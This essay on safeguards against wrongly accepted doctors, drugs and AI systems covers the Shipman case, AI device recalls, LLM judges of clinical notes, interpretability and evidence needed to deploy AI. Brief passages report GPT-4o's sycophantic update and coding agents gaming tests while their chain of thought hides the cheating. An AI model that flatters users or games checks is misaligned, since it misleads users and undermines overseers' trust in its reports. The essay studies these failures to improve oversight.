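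Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, point out that the records of complex agents are usually too long for anyone to review. They describe a cancer support system that links each intermediate step to a named source, so a doctor can look up the scan or paper behind a recommendation without reconstructing the model's entire line of reasoning.

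## Who notices when something was wrongly accepted?

Once an institution accepts a person or product, most safeguards work only if someone recognises a harm and reports it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered about 250 patients before anyone stopped him, partly because the deaths looked natural and he certified many of them himself.

### Complaints, lawsuits and withdrawals

American medical boards can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence, but they rely on complaints to identify whom to investigate. About 0.5% of doctors face board discipline each year, according to McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023) in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* They cite a study of 280 cases of serious wrongdoing, of which 97% involved repeated offences and at least 20% involved an ignored report.

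In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's board that the cancer doctor Farid Fata was giving patients drugs they didn't need. A year later the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata, who gave chemotherapy to some people who did not have cancer, continued until 2013, when his office manager filed a lawsuit and federal authorities investigated.

Patients can also sue for malpractice, but they must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation, and that this caused the injury. A bad outcome is not enough, since an operation might kill 8% of patients even when surgeons do it well. In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctor gave him no muscle relaxant. He lost because competent doctors disagreed about whether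 to use one. Occasionally the result is enough to infer negligence, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient.

Courts in malpractice cases examine a doctor's conduct, but usually only after a bad outcome, so a careless doctor whose patients recover by luck is rarely sued. Most injured patients don't sue either. When Harvard researchers reviewed some 30,000 records from New York hospitals for 1984, they found 280 patients injured by negligence, only 8 of whom had filed a claim.

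Doctors and patients can report a drug's suspected side effects, and the regulator can add a warning or seek the drug's withdrawal. Reporting works best when the harm is unusual. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects in 1961 because they had rarely seen babies with such severely shortened limbs. A heart attack in an older patient taking Vioxx did not stand out because heart attacks are common at that age.

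Software companies rely on error logs and users' complaints to find faults. Once someone notices a fault, the company can often roll back to the previous version, which is much easier than recovering a drug from people's homes.

### How Shipman escaped an investigation

According to the Gosport Independent Panel's *Unheeded warnings, the nurses’ concerns and their context*, Shipman was extremely popular with his patients, especially the elderly ones. Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice across the road, was the first person to take figures about his patients to the authorities. Cremation in England then required a second doctor's signature, and Shipman often asked her practice for it.

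The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) sets out what she told the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months. Her own practice had about three times as many patients, and 14 of them had died in that time. The deaths she knew about, which excluded burials and most deaths in hospital, therefore put the death rate among Shipman's patients at more than three times her practice's. A local undertaker had also noticed that many of the dead were elderly women, found at home and fully dressed, who had not seemed ill.

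The detective who took the case didn't understand the comparison of death rates and never asked to see the records behind it. The register office gave him about 20 of the 31 death certificates that Shipman had signed in six months. He then had Alan Banks, a doctor at the health authority, look through 14 patients' medical records.

Banks knew and respected Shipman, and nobody told him about the death rates. Thirteen of the 14 patients were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases. But Banks expected to find every suspicious feature in every case, and when he didn't, he concluded there was no pattern. He was also relying on notes Shipman had kept.

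Reynolds had told the detective that two bodies were still at the undertaker's. The inquiry thought that tests on them would have found morphine, but the detective never asked for any. He closed the case on 17 April 1998, and Shipman then murdered three more patients. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose will Shipman had forged. Her daughter, a solicitor, went to the police.

A count of deaths was better evidence here than a doctor's review of the files. The count couldn't show why the patients had died, but it was a good reason to order the tests that could.

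### Would monitoring death rates have caught him?

Statisticians later asked when routine monitoring could have raised an alarm. They used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that grew out of quality control in factories. A simple version that looks for a doubled death rate updates a running total each year:

```
New total = old total + (deaths × ln 2) − expected deaths
If the result is below zero, set it to zero.
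```

Suppose a doctor is expected to have 10 patient deaths a year, and an alarm sounds when the running total passes 3. With 10 deaths, the year's change is 6.9 − 10 = −3.1, so the total stays at zero. With 17 deaths a year, the total rises by 1.8 each year and passes 3 in the second. With 20, it passes 3 in the first year. A doctor with 14 deaths every year would never set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold would identify a dangerous doctor sooner, but it would also set off the alarm for more innocent doctors.

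Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that such a chart could have identified Shipman at the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest. The inquiry attributed at least 150 later deaths to him. But the chart was possible only in theory, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors.

False alarms would also have been a problem. When researchers applied the method to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, 12 set off the alarm. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the charts only as a screening tool, with a careful investigation after each alarm. The Post Office, by contrast, treated a shortfall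 in Horizon's accounts as proof of theft.

Monitoring became harder after 2004, when British patients began to register with a practice instead of a particular doctor. Excess deaths among one doctor's patients can go unnoticed when they are counted together with the deaths of colleagues' patients, and a murderer who knew about the charts could change practices before the total built up. In simulations based on Scottish data, three years of monitoring had a better than even chance of detecting a murderer only if the doctor killed about ten patients a year. The charts also had a false alarm rate of more than 15%, so investigators would have had to look into many innocent practices.

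### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices give the best evidence so far on how often regulators accept AI products that later need correcting. In the United States, nearly all AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, including 877 of the 903 in a review covered by RAPS (2025). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

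Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. No clinical validation had been reported for 40% of the recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public companies.

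Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for age, specialty and type of company. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the health department could not confirm the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a newer study, found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

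We can't tell from either study how many devices should have been recalled. Some recalls are for hardware faults unrelated to AI, and mistakes that nobody notices don't lead to recalls.

### When an update changes what the regulator accepted

A regulator approves a device as it exists at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that American regulators expect a device to stay largely the same and generally require a new submission for significant changes. AI developers want to change their products far more often than regulators expect.

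When the FDA approves a device, it can also approve a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. It can then make those changes without a new submission. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used in training.

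Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The European Commission has proposed similar plans for medical devices, but Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee at the time of application.

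A manufacturer may not even control the change, because many new products rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which can update it at any time. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the device maker may have little access to information about that model. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding paper asking for advice on how manufacturers should detect such updates. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and who should do the monitoring. That exchange would be reasonable only if the monitoring can detect errors that approval might miss.

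### One fault in every copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated version of GPT‑4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

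No one could withdraw a drug that quickly. But the speed depended on how obvious the fault was, and users' approval had helped to hide it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and people who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to complain.

Reynolds became suspicious by comparing the death rate among Shipman's patients with her own practice's. If every hospital in a region adopts the same faulty model, their results may worsen together, and none will stand out in such a comparison. A developer could preserve a comparison by leaving a random group of users on the old version for a while.

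It is often unclear who is liable when an AI system contributes to an injury. A doctor might be negligent for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one, and courts have had few chances to decide what a competent doctor would do. The patient could sue the manufacturer instead. In the United States, 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block such a suit, but the patient still has to prove what was wrong with the product, and the company holds most of the evidence. A new European product liability law expressly covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

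### Why auditors must check cases that nobody flagged

Some errors go unreported because users can't see them. Suppose an AI system writes up a doctor's appointments and omits from one note that the patient should seek emergency care if their chest pain returns. The note reads well, and the next person to open it can't tell that anything is missing.

Clinicians can't check every note, so developers use a second model as a judge to grade the notes and flag the doubtful ones. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that a judge can't flag errors it doesn't recognise. In a test they cite, eight judge designs detected added or altered content well but did little better than chance at detecting removed facts.

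An invented example shows what follows. A system writes 10,000 notes, of which 500 contain a serious error:

| Type of note | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invented fact | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Omits an emergency instruction | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Sound | 210 | 9,290 | 9,500 |
| All notes | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Clinicians who read all 300 flagged notes will find 90 errors but miss the other 410, which are in notes the judge didn't flag. They may then conclude that the judge works well and that fewer than 1% of notes are faulty.

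If the clinicians also read 200 unflagged notes chosen at random, they should find eight or nine errors, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 5,000. Eight errors would suggest that about 4% of the unflagged notes are faulty, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 8%. Even at 2%, the judge would miss more errors than it catches.

Overall agreement between a judge and clinicians can hide unsafe notes that the judge missed. In one of Abou Mrad and colleagues' examples, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones.

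The auditors have to compare each note with a transcript or recording, because the note alone doesn't show what was omitted. They also shouldn't know the judge's verdict, which could sway them. In a mammography study that the paper cites, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A small random sample will usually miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 notes has only a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a separate sample of high-risk cases.

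They also propose tracking how often clinicians and the judge disagree on audited cases, using the kind of CUSUM chart that statisticians applied to Shipman. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for AI judges. An alarm also wouldn't show whether the system, the judge or the mix of patients had changed, so someone would have to investigate before deciding what to roll back.

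## When are results enough to deploy an AI system?

Good results can justify deploying an AI system that nobody can explain, but only if the tests measured the right thing and people can cope with the errors that remain. Auditors can find some of those errors by checking random cases, though only once the system is in use. Philosophers and doctors disagree about what a hospital should know before it starts using such a system.

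### Accuracy or explanation?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that hospitals should not insist on AI they can explain. It makes sense to expect reasons from structural engineers, because they understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, but doctors rarely understand the body that well. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without knowing why it works. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work. Doctors also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses, using judgment they can't fully put into words.

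London argues that when theories are this unreliable, testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its staff can follow the calculation, more patients will get a wrong diagnosis. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", but doesn't think a good test score is enough. He says regulators should restrict each system to tasks for which it has been validated, and researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health.

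*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains what went wrong in the best-known counterexample, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could interpret. When a patient who had died was paired with one who had survived, a network rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time on one set of records. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight, did so 77% of the time.

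Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

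An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test records had also received intensive care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death would match the old records, but if the hospital relied on that prediction to send these patients home, 20% of them would die.

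The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they knew about it only because they had found it in a different model that they could read. If pregnant women also got extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could inspect and change every weight.

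London replies that the asthma prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care, but not to predict what would happen if asthmatic patients got less. London thinks the remedy is to test a system on the specific decision it will inform. Caruana also considers the prediction correct. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

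London is right about what the model predicted, but someone has to notice the mismatch before patients die because of it. A trial that counted deaths could reveal it, but only after some of those patients had died, and only if the researchers looked at asthmatic patients separately. If following the model's advice killed 75 asthmatic patients but saved 95 others, the trial would show 20 fewer deaths overall and the model would pass.

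Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that largely avoids the choice between accuracy and explanation. It uses a graph to score each fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and a few more graphs to score pairs of facts, then adds up the scores. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the total can redraw that graph. On records of 14,199 patients, the model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which are much harder to interpret. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was as accurate as the best of the original neural networks. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive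 care. So the 1990s team was probably right to worry about patterns it couldn't see.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, answer London's general argument without relying on the asthma case. They make three objections:

- Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, and then its accuracy helps nobody. Experts are especially prone to reject an algorithm after they see it make even a small mistake.
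- An accurate prediction does not guarantee better health, because the patient's outcome also depends on what doctors do with it.
- Hospitals may not have to choose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models people can read often match opaque ones, particularly when the data consist of meaningful facts such as blood pressure.

The second objection hardly counts against London, who for the same reason asked for trials that measure patients' health. The first is a prediction about how doctors will behave, which such trials can also test. If doctors ignore an opaque system, their patients will do no better than patients whose doctors don't have it. It is also unclear how much an explanation would help, since people who see explanations tend to trust AI more without getting much better at judging its answers.

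Rudin's argument is stronger, and the pneumonia data support it. If a hospital can get the same accuracy from a model it can understand, it has little reason to accept one it can't. But the pneumonia model used 46 named facts, and nobody can draw a comparable set of graphs for a language model that processes a patient's entire file.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring patients substantial benefits, and they don't want to ban them. They object to always putting accuracy first, which they say may be a lethal prejudice of its own, while London objects to always putting explanation first. Under both positions, a hospital can decide case by case, and evidence about patients' health matters more than a score on old records.

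### Should regulators ask for outcomes or procedures?

In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Health Care by Prioritizing Patient Outcomes*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024, John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego proposed that regulators require companies to show a clinically important benefit to patients before selling an AI tool. They were responding to an American executive order, since revoked, that relied more on technical tests and reports to the government. DHInsights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024) quotes their example of an AI system that talks to people with heart failure about their care. Researchers could compare ordinary care with and without the system and count deaths and emergency treatment.

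Their proposal would change much, because most AI devices now reach the American market without a prospective test on patients. Ayers and colleagues point to the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis.

That is a good argument for independent testing, but it doesn't show that every tool needs a trial of patients' outcomes, because anyone with hospital records could have counted the missed cases. A trial is needed to detect the less obvious failure, in which a system makes accurate predictions but patients are no better off. UC San Diego's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare* says the researchers accept that their proposal would be a heavy burden and may not be necessary for every use. According to Stanford Law School's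 *Stronger Oversight of Health Care AI*, a later report by experts convened by *JAMA* also recommended wider FDA oversight and better tools to measure how well AI works in clinics.

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on procedures. Its *Article 17* requires the developer of a high-risk system to have written procedures for designing and testing it, collecting and labelling data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. *Article 13* requires that users be able to interpret the system's output, and that the developer tell them how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. High-risk systems include AI in products such as medical devices, and programs that screen job applicants or detect cheating in exams.

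Such procedures are useful partly because results don't reveal every mistake. If a hiring program rejects someone who would have been excellent, the employer never learns of the mistake unless it hires some rejected applicants anyway. Records of where data came from can also reveal a problem before it harms anyone. A developer who had documented which pneumonia patients went to intensive care would have had reason to doubt the asthma prediction.

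A company can follow all these procedures and still sell a system that helps nobody, since neither article requires proof of a benefit. Ayers and colleagues are right to see this as a gap. Drug makers have to show a benefit in trials and pass factory inspections, and an AI system that changes often needs similar checks of both kinds.

### Five conditions

Results are enough to justify relying on a system if all of these hold:

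1. The measured result is the one that matters. Suppressing extra heartbeats did not qualify, because patients wanted to survive.
2. The test cases match the cases in use, including what people will do with the output. The pneumonia records failed on this point, since the hospital was going to change the patients' care.
3. Nobody has shaped the system to the test, whether by cheating, training or selection.
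4. Testing can confirm, by the rule of three, a failure rate that people can tolerate.
5. Someone will notice the remaining errors and be able to reverse them.

*Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* gives doctors similar questions to ask, including whether anyone has validated the system on patients like theirs, whether it improves health and whether anyone monitors it.

A system can fail several of these conditions and still be safe to use if someone fully checks every output before relying on it. Suppose a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, and then it doesn't matter how the program found them or how often it is wrong.

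Four uses of AI meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | AI-supported mammography | Coding agents | Machine-generated evidence in court | Computer-checked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right result | Nearly: missed cancers, but not deaths | No: tests omit much that maintainers care about | Seldom: the truth may never come out | Only if the formal theorem is the intended one |
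| Test cases match use | In similar screening programmes | Sometimes | Often doubtful | Not needed |
| Not shaped to the test | Probably | No: developers train agents on tests | Hard to tell without outside validation | Not needed |
| Tolerable failure rate within reach | Yes | For ordinary software, but not for aircraft | Rarely, if the output is the main evidence | Not needed |
| Errors noticed and reversible | Noticed within about two years, not always reversible | Often reversible, not always noticed | Noticed late or never, and hard to reverse | Mathematicians can correct a misstated theorem |
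| Every output fully checked | No | Rarely | No | Yes, as far as the logic goes |

### Mammography

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this method or to one supported by AI. In the AI-supported method, the AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

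| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if it raised the rate of these cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed narrowly. The difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance, though ecancer presents the 12% as an established reduction.

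The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised the share from 73.8% to 78.4%. Radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening anyway. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and treating those does not help the patient.

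Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of medical AI. The trial measured what radiologists and the AI system achieved together, so its results reflect any tendency of the radiologists to ignore the system or trust it too much. It was also large enough to study an event that affects fewer than 2 women in 1,000. A screening programme much like Sweden's could reasonably adopt the system without knowing how it reads a scan.

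The second condition is the weakest, because the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and radiologists with at least moderate experience. A hospital elsewhere could run the system on old scans from patients it knows did or didn't have cancer. That would show whether the system can read images from the hospital's machines, but not how less experienced radiologists would respond to its advice. To learn that, the hospital would have to introduce the system gradually and compare results. Kristina Lång, who led the research, recommends continuous monitoring, though a missed cancer can take two years to appear.

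The trial also does not show whether fewer women die. Longer follow-up might, but breast cancer deaths after screening are rare and slow to occur, so this would take many years. In the meantime, interval cancers are a reasonable surrogate because they are often more advanced than cancers found at screening.

### Coding agents

Coding agents fail the first condition because tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable, as METR's maintainers showed by rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Code review can supply some of the missing evidence, but a review that finds nothing wrong doesn't show that the code is secure.

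AI systems fail the third condition because developers train them to pass tests. Keeping some tests hidden helps, as long as they don't leak. A reviewer can also read a system's chain of thought for signs of cheating, but finding none is weak evidence that it didn't cheat, because models often leave out what influenced them.

Whether testing can show that software is reliable enough to deploy depends on the program. A photo-sharing site can tolerate an error in one of every 1,000 uploads, and its developers can test for that in an afternoon. No practical amount of testing could show that software is safe enough to control an aircraft. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such software meets its specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is safe.

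The last condition is partly under the developers' control. They can usually restore the previous version of a program, but they can't recall a leaked password. If they give an agent a copy of the data instead of the original, and let it propose changes but not publish them, its mistakes do less harm, though they are just as frequent. The team can then tolerate a higher failure rate and needs less testing to show that the agent meets it. Such limits can't show that the agent's work is good, and they don't protect anyone once a person approves a bad change without reading it.

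### Evidence in court

A court usually needs a machine's output because nobody knows what happened, so the court may never find out whether the output was right. A laboratory can test a DNA program on samples whose source it knows, but a crime-scene swab may contain a messier mixture than those samples. Draft Rule 707 would have judges consider that difference.

Good validation shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches an innocent person once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police compare a photograph with a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. A match is therefore a reason to investigate someone, but a poor reason to convict them.

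Error logs and source code can reveal a fault that affected the case, but they can't rule out one that nobody recorded or recognised. The best additional evidence is independent of the machine, such as a witness or stolen money in the defendant's account. Investigators still need to be careful with it, because once they have a suspect from a match, they may look only for evidence that fits.

Courts fail the fifth condition most badly. Seema Misra's conviction stood for more than ten years, and overturning it could not give back the time she spent in prison.

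### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can accept an AI's proof without knowing how the AI found it, as long as a computer has checked it. The proof is in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. A system that produced 1,000 bad proofs for every good one would still be useful, because the checker would reject the bad ones.

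The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, since every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, even though it doesn't establish the intended claim.

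A similar but much subtler problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. In early November, five experts wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking that the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

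Readers also have to check how much of an announcement the formal proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of this one counterexample, while the accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist. The check settles the conjecture because one counterexample is enough, but the broader result needs a separate check.

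The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. No proof checker could detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had already led to a dispute over credit in September. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any ties to other research.

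Specialists can compare a model's proof with earlier papers, and the developer's records can show what the model read while it worked. But if a paper was in the training data, even complete records may not show whether the model drew on it or found the same idea independently. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to the people who did the earlier work and to universities that hire and promote people based on what they have proved.

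### What it costs to demand too much

Requiring more evidence can also harm people. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for each year it delayed using AI. Some of those women would probably live longer with earlier treatment, but nobody knows how many.

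The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the full results came out in January 2026. Interim results in 2023 had already shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. A country short of radiologists had a reasonable case for adopting it then, since a radiologist still read every scan and the country's screening programme could have gone back to double reading. By waiting, the country would have learned that interval cancers probably didn't rise by more than 18%. If regulators required a trial this long for every new version, hospitals would always be using software that was years out of date.

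Demanding an explanation can also do harm. In the 1990s, the pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could inspect. That was sensible because the more accurate model might have sent asthmatic patients home to die, but other patients may have received worse predictions as a result. If researchers had never found an accurate model that people could read, hospitals would have had to accept those worse predictions indefinitely.

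Another reason process requirements can be slow is that someone has to define them first. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that developers who follow official technical standards comply with the corresponding rules. The bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

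In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers acknowledged that these and other delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems and allowed the European Commission to limit duties that duplicate equally protective rules for particular products. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

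Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time. People who favour strict rules also have reason to complain, because until the new dates the people these systems affect must do without the Act's requirements for testing, monitoring and incident reports.

The evidence a regulator demands should depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could reverse it. A program that drafts appointment reminders needs much less evidence than one that decides who goes to intensive care. For systems in between, a health service can begin to benefit while it collects evidence. It could introduce a new system at a few hospitals each month, in random order, and compare their patients with those at hospitals still waiting.
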